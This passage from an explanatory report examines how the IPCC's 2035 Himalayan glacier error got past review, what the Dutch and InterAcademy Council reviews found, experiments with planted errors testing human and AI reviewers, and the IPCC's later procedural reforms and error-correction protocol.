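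The analysts had no criticism of 24 of the 32 statements. They found a minor error in one and made comments on the other seven, three of them major. One of the major comments again concerned the Asia chapter. The summary projected that freshwater would become scarcer in Central, South, East and South-East Asia, and the analysts doubted that the evidence covered all of those regions.

The agency concluded that no error undermined the summary's conclusions. However, the sentences it sampled were among the most closely read in the whole report and would not have included the 2035 claim. In the chapters' main text, the analysts found one more major error, five minor ones and four faulty references, but they checked that text only where their search led them, so these counts can't be used to calculate an error rate for the chapters.

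### How the other errors got in

Four of the agency's cases show how differently a claim could go wrong.

| Claim in the 2007 report | What the evidence supported | What went wrong | In the Synthesis Report's summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the Netherlands is below sea level | 26% is below sea level, and rivers could flood another 29% | The Dutch agency supplied faulty text | No |
| Changes in wind and turbulence could cut the productivity of South African fisheries by 50–60% | Extreme wind and turbulence could become 50–60% less frequent | The authors misread a study | No |
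| 75–250 million Africans will face increased water stress by 2020 | 90–220 million | The authors added up ranges from different model runs | Yes |
| Yields from rain-fed farming could fall by up to 50% in some African countries by 2020 | Moroccan cereal yields might halve in dry years and fall 10% in normal ones | The authors generalised from a report whose own source nobody could find | Yes |

After the glacier story broke, a journalist at the weekly Vrij Nederland checked what the IPCC had written about the Netherlands and found a mistake in the share of the country below sea level. Maarten Hajer, director of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, told reporters that someone had run two figures together while shortening a long report and nobody had noticed, according to the Press Herald. The Europe chapter's authors had got their information from people who knew the subject,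 as the Asia chapter's authors should have done. The agency accepted that the Europe authors were not to blame for trusting a Dutch agency about Dutch land. Checking might not have helped them much, since a 2005 commentary in Nature had put 60 percent of the country below sea level.

Specialists were also involved in the water error. Nigel Arnell, whose study supplied the ranges, was a lead author of another chapter in the same volume. At the time, he too thought it appropriate to add the ranges up. He later noticed the problem himself and recalculated the total.

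The claim about African crops is the closest parallel to the 2035 claim. The Africa chapter cited a 2003 report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank. That report relied partly on documents that Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia had submitted under the UN climate convention, and only Morocco's gave a figure for 2020. Morocco's document cited a 2001 study that neither the Dutch analysts nor the IPCC's authors could produce. The IPCC's authors had apparently added the claim after the second review, and the analysts found no reviewer's comment that explained the addition.

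Even so, the crop claim reached the report's summary, which government delegates approved line by line. Guy Midgley had thought the 2035 date could hardly have survived such a plenary review. This case suggests his confidence was misplaced, at least for a claim that sounds plausible.

When the agency questioned the crop figure, the authors could show that yields in the three countries had fallen by nearly 70 percent in individual years between 2000 and 2006. A halving in a dry year was therefore believable, and the main fault was that readers would mistake it for a fall in average yields. The Asia authors could not have defended the 2035 date in a similar way.

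### The choice of bad news

The analysts also noticed that the 32 statements were nearly all about harm. The summary named African crops that would probably do worse in a warmer climate and left out those that would probably do better. It reported how many more people would be short of water because of climate change, but not that population growth would leave far more people short of water. In some cases it gave only the worst figure in a range.

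Martin Parry, who co-chaired Working Group II, told the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency that the summary emphasized harmful impacts because he had asked authors for the impacts that mattered most. Most of those were harmful, he said, because people have adapted to the climate they already have. He added that people can often take advantage of the benefits without help from policy. The agency called this a "risk-oriented" approach, which governments had in effect endorsed by approving the summary. It accepted the approach as legitimate but wanted the IPCC to explain it and also give the full range of impacts.

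The agency's analysts admitted that they had thought the summary was alarmist until Parry and the authors explained it. This is relevant to the allegation that Lal wanted to put pressure on politicians. Working Group II did favour bad news when choosing what to put in its summaries, but that was editorial policy. Choosing the worst of several supported findings is different from printing an unsupported one.

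News outlets emphasized different parts of the Dutch findings. BBC News' *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report* led with the main conclusions, which the agency had upheld. The Associated Press (2010) led with the agency taking the blame for one error and finding more small ones. Crikey, an Australian news site, accused The Australian of misrepresenting the review with a headline that called the UN's climate report "one-sided". The agency had used that word to describe the selection of impacts, which it also called essential. Schiermeier (2010) ended his story in Nature with the remark that asking people to trust experts "is just no longer enough". The IPCC welcomed the review as confirmation of its key conclusions, according to IISD (2010).

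### What the InterAcademy Council was asked to do

In March 2010 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the IPCC's procedures and management, including its use of literature that had not been peer reviewed and its ways of correcting errors. The Council had to explain how wrong statements of the kind the Dutch analysts had looked for got into IPCC reports. Its remit excluded climate science itself and whether the IPCC had represented that science correctly.

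The council appointed a committee of twelve, with Harold Shapiro as chair and the South African environmental scientist Roseanne Diab as vice-chair. It had four months, because governments needed the results before a meeting in October. The committee met three times and sent a questionnaire to the IPCC's authors, government representatives and critics, which it also posted online for anyone to answer. More than 400 people contributed. The committee also heard from critics in person, including John Christy, a climate scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville.

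### The diagnosis of the glacier case

The committee used the archived comments and replies to reconstruct what had happened to the 2035 claim in review. It found that the authors had not carefully considered two thoughtful comments, David Saltz's about the contradiction and Hayley Fowler's about the Karakoram. It also found that the review editors had failed to make sure that the authors dealt with the comments and that the text reflected the disagreement Fowler had pointed out. The InterAcademy Council added that the case "also points to insufficient evaluation of non-peer-reviewed literature" by the lead authors.

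In this account, the IPCC had adequate rules but people did not follow them. *Climate change research* (Diab, 2011) attributed the mistake to a failure of the review process. In *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (Marder, 2010), Shapiro made the same complaint about the IPCC in general, saying that it didn't always label sources that lacked peer review or insist that review editors do their job.

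Better replies to the reviewers would not necessarily have removed the date. The replies in the file are careless, and a review editor who read them could have sent them back. But the authors could have satisfied Saltz by deleting the sentence about the shrinking area, and Fowler by making an exception for the Karakoram. Every comment would then have had a proper answer, and governments would still have received a volume that said most Himalayan glaciers would be gone in 28 years.

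Later accounts overstated the reviewers' objections. Diab wrote that they had questioned the conclusion that the glaciers would disappear by 2035, but Saltz had only pointed out a contradiction, and Fowler had expressed doubt only about the very large Karakoram glaciers. Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes* attributed the demand for a reference or a deletion to Saltz. The Indian government had made that demand, about a different document. If a reviewer of the chapter had made it, the case for blaming the review process alone would be much stronger.

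The third point in the diagnosis, about the source, comes closest to the real problem, because judging the WWF report required knowing something about glaciers or consulting someone who did. In its analysis of the case, the committee did not mention that the team had no glaciologist, although Lal had said so publicly months earlier. It also left out Georg Kaser's warning. This is partly because the committee was reviewing procedures from a file of comments and replies, which would mostly show faults in how people handled comments.

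### The committee's wider findings

The committee thought that the 90,000 comments on drafts of the 2007 report had stretched the authors' ability to respond. The number of relevant publications had also grown, from about 5,000 in 1991–1995 to about 19,000 in 2001–2005. Marder cites a first draft in which 35 pages of text and references drew 105 pages of comments.

Shapiro acknowledged that he was speculating when he linked the glacier error to this overload. The InterAcademy Council's own table of comments gives some reason to doubt the link, because most of the other teams in Working Group II had more comments to handle. The average chapter in the group's volume received about 1,850 over the two rounds, roughly 300 more than the Asia chapter.

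The committee found that the IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors. Some working group co-chairs had drawn up their own, but few of the people who wrote to the committee knew why some scientists were chosen and others were not. Scientists in developing countries complained that their governments didn't always nominate the best candidates, either because officials didn't know who the best candidates were or because they put politics first.

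The regional chapters also had lead authors who came almost entirely from the region they were writing about, and five of the seven regional chapters that the committee counted had at most one contributing author from elsewhere. This was a problem because some of the leading experts on a region live outside it, as Kaser and Graham Cogley did. The shortage of outside authors can't fully explain the error in the Asia chapter, though, because the region had glaciologists of its own.

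IPCC rules required authors to mark sources that were unpublished or not peer reviewed. The committee searched the 2007 volumes for sources marked this way and found few. With the missing labels, readers would have known which statements relied on material that no journal had checked.

The committee's sharpest criticism was of how Working Group II expressed certainty. The volume's summary gave 71 conclusions about future impacts, many without a date or the amount of warming they assumed. The authors had "very high confidence", for example, that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. The committee objected that nobody could refute such a statement, so the rating meant little. Shapiro compared this confidence to being certain that it will rain in New York at some point next year.

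Other ratings were too high for the evidence. The claim about African crop yields was rated high confidence, although it came from a report that the Dutch analysts could trace only to a missing study. The committee pointed out that the words "up to" arguably made the claim true whatever happened to yields.

Unlike the vague statements, the 2035 claim gave a date and two areas, so anyone who knew the subject could show that it was wrong, and glaciologists did. A vaguer sentence about the glaciers shrinking rapidly in the coming decades would have attracted no attention, even if it had come from the same magazine.

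### Recommendations on authors, sources and review

The InterAcademy Council recommended that the IPCC adopt formal criteria for choosing lead authors and bring in experts from outside a region when they could make an essential contribution. Authors would also have to document that they had considered the full range of scientific views. These proposals could have put a glaciologist on the Asia team, but none required anyone to check that a chapter's authors had expertise in every subject in its outline, so a team could meet every criterion for scientific standing and regional balance and still lack expertise in one of its subjects.

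The committee asked for better guidance on how to evaluate grey literature, a list of unacceptable types, and enforcement of the labelling rule. Many of the people it consulted would have excluded newspaper articles and advocacy groups' reports. Such a ban would have ruled out the citation of WWF but not necessarily the claim, which the authors had put in their draft long before they cited a source for it.

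The committee borrowed the US National Research Council's method for handling review comments. Soon after the comments arrive, the review editors summarise the most important ones, and the authors must answer these in detail. Other substantive comments get a short reply, and corrections of grammar get none. This would have suited the Asia chapter well, because it would have separated Saltz's remark about the contradiction from his request to delete "the". But the method depends on review editors recognising which comments matter, and the committee had just found that the chapter's two review editors hadn't made sure the authors dealt with the important ones. It thought clearer instructions and some staff support would help.

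The committee also wanted authors to say, at least in the summaries, how much evidence they had for a conclusion and how far experts agreed. It wanted them to give a numerical probability only for a well-defined outcome with enough evidence. These recommendations might have done more to prevent the 2035 claim than any change to the review process, because part of the claim was in the Technical Summary, whose authors would have had to say that the evidence was limited or look for more.

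The IPCC needed someone who could deal with errors in published reports between its annual meetings. Its leaders had blamed their slow response in January partly on a vacant communications post and a breakdown in relations with the working groups' support units, which had disbanded after the 2007 report. The InterAcademy Council's committee proposed a full-time executive director and an executive committee that could approve minor corrections.

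### Reviewers from other working groups and an independent body

The InterAcademy Council committee made two of its most useful suggestions outside its report's formal recommendations. It observed that even the IPCC's long review "does not produce critical review comments on every subject" in its reports. It suggested seeking more qualified reviewers where needed, and wrote that the best ones might be authors from another working group. Elsewhere it listed appointing such reviewers as one of several ways to connect the groups. It also suggested publishing Working Group I's volume a year or more before the others, so that the other groups' authors could use it.

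A glaciologist from Working Group I who had to read the Asia chapter's page on glaciers would almost certainly have stopped the claim. The committee did not formally recommend this kind of review, which it had in mind mainly for issues that supported key conclusions or came up in several chapters. A single case study near the end of a regional chapter might not have qualified.

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had gone further on this point. It called the existing review rather passive, because experts commented on whatever interested them and nobody made sure they covered the rest. It recommended that the IPCC assign at least a few qualified reviewers to each part of the text. It also wanted governments to pay for chapter assistants, who would check references and compare statements about the regional climate with Working Group I's volume. Both proposals directly address the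 gap in the Asia team's knowledge, although having a few specialists review every passage of a thousand-page volume would require a lot of work from volunteers.

The committee's second idea was an independent review body. The co-chairs of a working group are responsible for its volume and also choose the review editors who are supposed to oversee its authors. The committee wrote that even its own recommendations would not make such a review "truly independent". Someone who had no part in writing the report would have to choose the review editors and receive their verdicts.

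The National Research Council already had such a system, with a review committee of about 30 academy members that reported directly to its governing board. The InterAcademy Council used a similar system for its own report. Twelve outside experts commented on the draft, and two monitors appointed by the council's co-chairs checked that the committee had considered the comments. For the IPCC, the committee mentioned a small group reporting to the new executive committee, or an outside scientific organisation. It recommended neither, because it was unclear which scientific body had the standing and capacity for so large a task.

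An independent body would have given the review editors more authority over the Asia authors but no knowledge of glaciers, so the first of the two ideas is the better remedy for this error.

### Reactions

Many scientists thought the errors were marginal. The committee cited a letter to Science by Peter Gleick of the Pacific Institute, a California research group, and 253 co-authors as an example of the argument that neither the errors nor the stolen emails undermined the main findings on how humans affect the climate. The argument is correct, but those findings belong to Working Group I. It is a weaker defence of Working Group II, whose readers wanted to know what would happen to particular rivers and harvests.

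Gary Yohe of Wesleyan University, an IPCC lead author, welcomed the idea of an executive director. He told Marder that such a person could have responded to the Himalayan mistake quickly "rather than let it fester". Joel Smith of Stratus Consulting, also a lead author, agreed that authors had to be careful in stating their confidence.

Others had asked for more than the committee proposed. Mike Hulme of the University of East Anglia had suggested replacing the three working groups with separate assessments of global science, regional conditions and policy. Christy complained that lead authors often left out views they disagreed with. He and Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair, had also raised the possibility of a web-based assessment that scientists would update continuously. The InterAcademy Council left the structure of the working groups for the IPCC to consider and wrote only that new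 approaches such as the web-based one merited attention. Some respondents to its questionnaire suggested a small trial. A continuously updated text would have made the 2035 date much easier to correct, but it would still have needed glaciologists willing to read the Asia pages.

Reporters were more interested in whether Pachauri would keep his job. The committee had recommended that the chair serve for only one assessment, and Pachauri had already led one and begun a second. According to Science News, he avoided saying whether he would step down and promised to abide by the IPCC's decision.

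## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

The InterAcademy Council blamed the Asia chapter's authors and review editors for mishandling reviewers' comments. Its diagnosis doesn't show whether more careful people would have caught the 2035 claim or whether reviewers usually miss mistakes like it. Real drafts can't be used to measure how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contain. Researchers at medical journals have therefore planted errors in papers, sent the papers to reviewers and counted how many the reviewers reported.

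### Errors planted in medical papers

In a trial published in 1998, Godlee et al. introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they found. This suggests that the IPCC's practice of archiving comments under reviewers' names won't make them catch more errors.

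Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a larger trial at the BMJ, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers took part, knowing that the papers belonged to a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second article on the trial, reported that the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3 in the third, which means a typical reviewer missed about two-thirds of them.

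Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 percent of those who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject them. Reviewers of medical trials know to look for this flaw, but they were worse at catching errors about a study's context, which a standard list of methodological faults is less likely to bring to mind.

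These averages could be too high or too low. Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. Others discovered that the papers were altered versions of published ones and searched harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had also found fewer errors in it than those who stayed, so the later averages are probably slightly too high.

### Whether training helps

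Before the second paper, Schroter and colleagues gave some of the reviewers a one-day workshop and others a self-teaching package. On that paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and untrained reviewers 2.13. Most of those trained had expected their reviews to improve, but by the third paper, about six months after the training, their advantage was no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), which pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although results varied widely between trials.

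Reviewers seem to do better with a narrower task. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), junior researchers who used an online checklist to look for missing information in reports of randomised trials were more accurate than the journals' usual review process. But medical researchers have agreed on what a trial report must contain, and no comparable list exists for a chapter on Asia. Reviewers of assessment reports could still use a checklist to confirm that every date and quantity has a source, which the 2035 claim lacked in both review drafts.

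Jean Palutikof, who told the Asia authors in 2005 that their statements were too general, later studied the IPCC's review process. In *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, Palutikof, Boulter and colleagues (2023) recommend reviewer training, among other changes. The medical trials suggest that a short course would achieve little. The paper also calls for reviews to be reported consistently, which seems more promising because researchers could then evaluate them systematically.

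### How often a source fails to support the claim

A reviewer who doesn't know a field can still check whether a cited source contains the claim. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that together checked 32,074 citations this way. They estimate that 16.9 percent were wrong. About half of these, 8 percent of all citations, were major errors, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all.

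An early study found both minor and major citation errors. In a minor one, the authors wrote of 42 patients when their source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, the authors stated that immediate memory is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that don't mention the syndrome.

The rate of quotation errors has not improved in 40 years. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put it at 25.4 percent, and the later figure is lower because the method changed. Many of the studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older studies to allow for this, the rate fell to 17 percent. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) made a similar correction and got 14.5 percent.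 Other fields seem no better. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found errors in almost 20 percent of citations in psychology journals and another that found them in 25 percent of a sample from journals such as Nature and Science.

By these standards the Asia chapter's reference to WWF was a major error, because it followed the sentence about area instead of the one about the glaciers disappearing. If it had come one sentence earlier, it would have passed a basic check, though a strict checker would still have objected that WWF was only repeating someone else's claim. Baethge and Jergas call this a secondary quotation and advise authors to avoid it. They also point out that an accurate quotation is of little use if the source is wrong.

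### From medical journals to assessment reports

A detection rate of 30 percent per reviewer is probably too optimistic for a claim like the 2035 date. Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent nearly two hours on each paper, but IPCC reviewers comment on whatever parts they choose, and the date was on page 46 of a chapter draft. Schroter and her colleagues had also picked trials about medical records and communication so that reviewers from any branch of medicine would be familiar with the subject, but few of the Asia chapter's reviewers knew much about glaciers.

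An IPCC chapter has many more reviewers than a journal article, which partly makes up for the errors each reviewer misses. But a journal editor can reject a paper, whereas IPCC lead authors decide for themselves how to respond to comments.

The citation studies are harder to apply because they rarely examined grey literature. About 40 percent of the references in Working Group II's 2001 volume were not to journal articles. Such sources are often harder to obtain and check, so the error rate could well be higher than in medicine, but these studies can't show that it is.

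### AI models as checkers

Researchers have also begun to test AI models with planted errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) altered machine learning papers by inserting errors that undermined a central claim, then asked five models to locate the faulty passage. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5, with a second pass to remove false alarms. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared several review programs on papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

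| Test | Errors caught by the best system | Errors caught by several systems together | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 39% | not given | ten guesses allowed per paper |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% | one system only | 17% of the mistakes it reported in published papers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 72% | 83% | not measured directly |
| Litvak | 71% | 93% | not measured |

The best of these systems caught a much larger share of errors than the BMJ's reviewers did, but the comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026 and notes that developers have since upgraded their models.

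The systems also make many comments that someone has to read. The one that caught 71 of Litvak's errors made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. When Nguyen and colleagues offered a review program to the public, users disliked 283 of its comments, and 109 of those were false alarms.

Bianchi's checker flagged a paper that had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. It could not search for the true figure, so it must have learned it in training. A similar system might have flagged the Asia chapter's figure for the area of the Himalayan glaciers, which was fifteen times too large. The date of 2035 would have been harder to catch, because it had appeared in several newspapers and magazines by 2006, and a model trained on them might have treated it as fact. The best system in Nguyen's test caught 83 percent of false claims but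 only 47 percent of small changes to formulas and numbers, which are more like the error in the Pindari glacier's rate of retreat.

All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the authors' assurance that they had reported everything they measured, and no system flagged the omission. Human reviewers sometimes notice what is missing, as Clair Hanson did with the glacier section's references.

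Models also detect some kinds of bad citation much more easily than others. A database search exposes most invented references. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested the harder problem of real sources that don't support the claim, using citations from American court documents. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, models detected the error at least 93 percent of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they detected it in 37 to 61 percent of citations from court opinions, even though they were given the text of the cited page. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right subject.

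Huang and colleagues found the same error in a small model checking scientific citations. The model accepted a precise statistic about the age at which sudden infant deaths occur because the cited abstract was on the same topic, although the abstract didn't contain the numbers. Extra training corrected this on a standard dataset, but the models still did poorly on real citations from science journals. Most of the models tested were small or dated from early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. A checker that made this error would have accepted the WWF report, which is about shrinking Himalayan glaciers, as a source for the sentence about their area.

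A checker that catches more errors often raises more false alarms. In Verma's test on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37 percent of the wrong page numbers and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound citations. GPT-4o caught 61 percent and flagged 35 percent of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, caught 60 percent and flagged 13 percent.

Suppose a long report has 1,000 citations and 80 are seriously wrong, the rate in medicine. A checker that performed like GPT-5.4 would flag 48 of the 80, along with about 120 of the 920 sound ones. Someone would have to look up 168 sources to find the 48 errors. That is far less work than looking up all 1,000, but 32 errors would remain.

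### Four steps from error to correction

Review removes an error only if someone competent to recognise it reads the passage, notices the problem and comments on it, and the authors then act. The chance *p* that a particular reviewer reports the error is the product of the chances of the first three steps. If *N* reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Multiplying this by the chance that the authors act gives the chance that review removes the error.

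As an illustration, suppose that ten non-specialists each have a 5 percent chance of reporting an error. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the group reports it about 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that one specialist has a 90 percent chance of reading the passage, a 99 percent chance of noticing the error if so, and a 90 percent chance of commenting after noticing it. That specialist reports the error about 80 percent of the time. Matching this would take 32 non-specialists.

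The ten non-specialists have a 40 percent chance of catching an error only if they miss things independently of one another. If they have all read the same newspapers and have the same gaps in their knowledge, they will tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, either all ten see the problem or none does, so the group has the same 5 percent chance as one person. In a milder case, no member can spot half of the errors, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting any one of the rest. Each person's average is still 5 percent, but the group's chance falls to 33 percent.

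| Reviewers (illustrative) | Someone reports the error | Error removed if authors act on 9 in 10 reports | Error removed if authors act on 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten non-specialists, independent | 40% | 36% | 10% |
| Ten non-specialists, half of errors invisible to all | 33% | 29% | 8% |
| Ten non-specialists who see or miss everything together | 5% | 4.5% | 1% |
| One specialist | 80% | 72% | 20% |

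The last column is plausible. By Banerjee and Collins's count, the Asia authors fully made only two of the eight revisions they reported. At that rate, even reviewers who found every error would get only a quarter of them removed. The model does not account for authors being more likely to act when several reviewers make the same objection.

The specialist's advantage also depends on whether they read the passage. If the chance of that drops from 90 to 10 percent, the specialist reports the error only about 9 percent of the time, hardly more often than one of the non-specialists. Working Group I's glaciologists could have spotted the mistake, but none of them commented on the glacier section. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency later set out to review all of Working Group II's next draft report. *Innovating the IPCC review process*, by van der Veer, Visser and colleagues, describes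 how the agency recruited PhD students to help it finish in the time allowed.

In the glacier case, the first three steps succeeded at least once, when David Saltz pointed out the contradiction. Given how much reviewers miss in experiments, the IPCC was fairly lucky that he noticed it. The fourth step failed because the authors left the contradiction in. Georg Kaser's warning doesn't count as a comment in this model, since he seems to have sent it outside the formal review.

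The Asia authors were already answering review comments badly, and more reviewers would have given them more comments to answer. The InterAcademy Council's proposal that review editors pick out the most important comments addresses that failure.

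## 2010 to 2026: what the IPCC changed and how later reports fared

The IPCC's member governments met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010, six weeks after the InterAcademy Council published its review. They accepted most of the recommendations, some only in principle, and set up task groups to turn the harder ones into rules. They took the main decisions in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, and in June 2012 the IPCC (2012) announced that the work was complete. In *Statement by IAC*, the InterAcademy Council's co-chairs said they were pleased that governments had adopted so many of the recommendations. But governments had also declined or weakened several.

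| What the InterAcademy Council recommended | What governments decided |
|---|---|
| Formal criteria for choosing authors, with outside experts on regional chapters where essential | Adopted, with gender balance and a mix of new and experienced authors |
| Stricter rules on grey literature, and labels on such sources | Stricter rules, no labels |
| Review editors pick out the main comments, which authors answer in detail | Left to guidance |
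| A common approach to uncertainty | Adopted as guidance |
| An executive committee with three independent members | A committee of IPCC office-holders |
| An elected executive director | Declined |
| One term for the chair and the heads of working groups | Adopted, but governments may allow a second |
| A conflict of interest policy | Adopted |

### Magazines barred and labels dropped

In its Abu Dhabi decisions, the IPCC (2011) replaced the old rule on unpublished sources with a procedure for all literature. Newspapers and magazines are now "in general" not valid sources of scientific information, and authors may not use blogs, social networks, broadcasts or personal communications. They can still use reports from governments, companies and "other organizations", which can include campaign groups. Under these rules, the Asia authors should not have relied on Down To Earth. They could still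 have cited the WWF report if they had checked its quality, which the old rule already required.

The InterAcademy Council had also wanted the IPCC to enforce its rule on labelling sources that no journal had reviewed. The IPCC's *Compilation of comments received from Governments* (2010) shows that Belgium, Italy and New Zealand supported this. But the task group on procedures consulted the working groups' support units and decided that labelling was impractical. In its proposals, which the IPCC (2011) circulated a month before the Abu Dhabi session, the group argued that the line between reviewed and unreviewed work is often unclear, since some institutes review their reports thoroughly and some journal articles are worse than those reports. It also argued that labelling thousands of titles would take staff time and lead to misjudgements.

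The InterAcademy Council complained that authors were ignoring a rule, and the IPCC responded by dropping it. Delegates in Abu Dhabi agreed to the change, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011), which mentions reports from the World Bank and the International Energy Agency as awkward cases. The new procedure requires only that every source appear in the reference list.

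The task group had a point, since readers would learn little about a World Bank report's quality from a label. But authors can add a label without any expertise, whereas the Asia team would have needed a glaciologist to judge the WWF report properly.

Governments also softened other parts of the task group's draft. In the draft, review editors "will ensure" that authors follow the rules when selecting and using unreviewed sources. In the adopted version, review editors "support and provide guidance", and the coordinating lead authors must ensure that their own chapter complies. The draft would also have put these sources online for reviewers and readers, but governments kept the older arrangement, under which reviewers must ask for any source that is not publicly available.

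### Cross-checks between working groups

The task group noted that experts had not sufficiently reviewed some parts of Working Group II's 2007 volume. It proposed that lead authors from other working groups check passages within their fields. For example, glaciologists from Working Group I could read what Working Group II wrote about glaciers. The group wrote that such checks "would help prevent errors like the Himalaya glacier error". Of all the changes, this one best fits the glacier error, though no formal recommendation had called for it.

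The adopted rule is a little weaker than the draft, which would have had co-chairs organise the reviews so that reviewers covered every text, graphic, table and box. The final version has the co-chairs "seeking to ensure complete coverage of all content". The other group's "relevant Authors and Co-Chairs" should still cross-check material that concerns both groups, and this remains in the IPCC's procedures.

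The rule depends on somebody recognising that a passage needs a cross-check, and the support unit did not recognise this for the Asia chapter in 2006. It also gives the other group's authors no power over the text.

The proposal to sort review comments by importance fared worse. New Zealand supported it but warned that detailed written answers would add to the workload of authors and support units. Governments asked the working group leaders to write guidance in time for the next assessment and left open whether to change the rules later. The procedures still contain no sorting step. Belgium had also pointed out that a larger role for review editors might need extra money, and Finland had suggested assistant review editors. The procedures now allow up to four review editors per chapter instead of two, but the editors' duties are largely unchanged.

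The task group also discussed hiding reviewers' names from authors, which Working Group III had tried in a special report on carbon capture, but left the question for a later meeting. Governments agreed that the IPCC would post drafts, comments and replies on its website after accepting a report.

### Choosing authors and rating evidence

The new criteria for author teams cover views, expertise, geography, gender and experience with the IPCC. The elected officers who choose the authors must report to governments on how far they met these aims. Governments and observer organisations are supposed to suggest experts "for each area in the Report", but the selection rules still don't require a chapter team to include an expert for each area.

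Governments endorsed a guidance note on uncertainty that applies to all three working groups. Authors now have to base their ratings mainly on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. The note could have helped even a team without a glaciologist, because counting sources is much easier than evaluating them.

### A committee without outsiders

Finland called an executive director essential, and Italy also supported the post. New Zealand agreed in principle but considered it a management job and could not see why governments should elect someone to it. In Abu Dhabi there was broad agreement that the proposal did not fit the way the United Nations works, so the head of the secretariat remained an appointed official with much the same duties.

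Governments created an executive committee to deal with urgent matters between their meetings. Its members are the IPCC's chair and vice-chairs and the heads of the working groups and of the task force on greenhouse gas inventories. The InterAcademy Council had wanted three independent members, some from outside climate research. Without them, the people who run the assessments also oversee the response to alleged errors. The one-term limit applied only from the next election, so it did not force Rajendra Pachauri out.

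The conflict of interest policy took longer to negotiate. Delegates argued about whose finances an author should disclose, and settled on those of anyone with whom the author has a substantial business or "relevant shared interest". They removed a requirement to disclose membership of a government delegation. Britain's delegates remarked on the irony of people negotiating a policy that might apply to themselves. The policy was overdue, but it would not have affected the 2035 claim, since nobody has shown that any of the Asia authors stood to gain from that claim.

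### How the error protocol works

The IPCC had no set procedure for handling reported errors when glaciologists challenged the 2035 claim. Its elected officers were discussing one by May 2010 (IPCC, 2010), three months before the InterAcademy Council reported. According to the IPCC's summary of its reforms, the InterAcademy Council discussed the problem but made no explicit recommendation.

Governments adopted the protocol in 2011 and amended its deadlines in 2013. It covers errors of fact that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), nobody can use it to add findings that appeared after a report's cut-off date.

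The version published by the IPCC (2013) sets out the steps for an error in a chapter:

1. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which logs it and forwards it to the current heads of the working group.
2. They decide with the group's other elected officers whether to act, and can close the case at this point only if they all agree that no action is needed.
3. Otherwise they ask the chapter's coordinating lead authors whether the text is wrong.
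4. If the authors agree that it is, they and the heads of the working group decide whether the correction "requires expertise beyond the author team". If it does, a team with at least two outside experts has two months to propose a correction.
5. If the authors disagree, a small review group examines the passage. If that doesn't settle the matter, a committee of at least three people who had no part in drafting the chapter takes over.

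The fourth step would have been very useful in 2005 because it requires someone to ask whether a chapter's authors know enough about a subject. The IPCC's procedures do not require anyone to ask this while the authors are writing.

Resolving a disputed claim could take eight months, however, because the IPCC can take two months to appoint each of the two review bodies, and each has two months to report. In January 2010 Murari Lal "outright rejected" the idea that the IPCC was wrong, which would have led to the fifth step of the protocol. Under pressure from the press, the IPCC withdrew the 2035 claim less than seven weeks after the BBC reported the mistake.

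The original authors can also block a correction, because the protocol requires their agreement. If they keep refusing, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", a notice that reports the alleged error and leaves it for a later assessment to resolve. Readers would at least learn of the dispute, which the online chapter did not mention in December 2009.

### Himalayan glaciers in later reports

Graham Cogley, who had helped expose the 2035 claim, became a contributing author of the Asia chapter and a lead author of the freshwater chapter in Working Group II's 2014 volume. Georg Kaser was again a lead author of Working Group I's chapter on ice.

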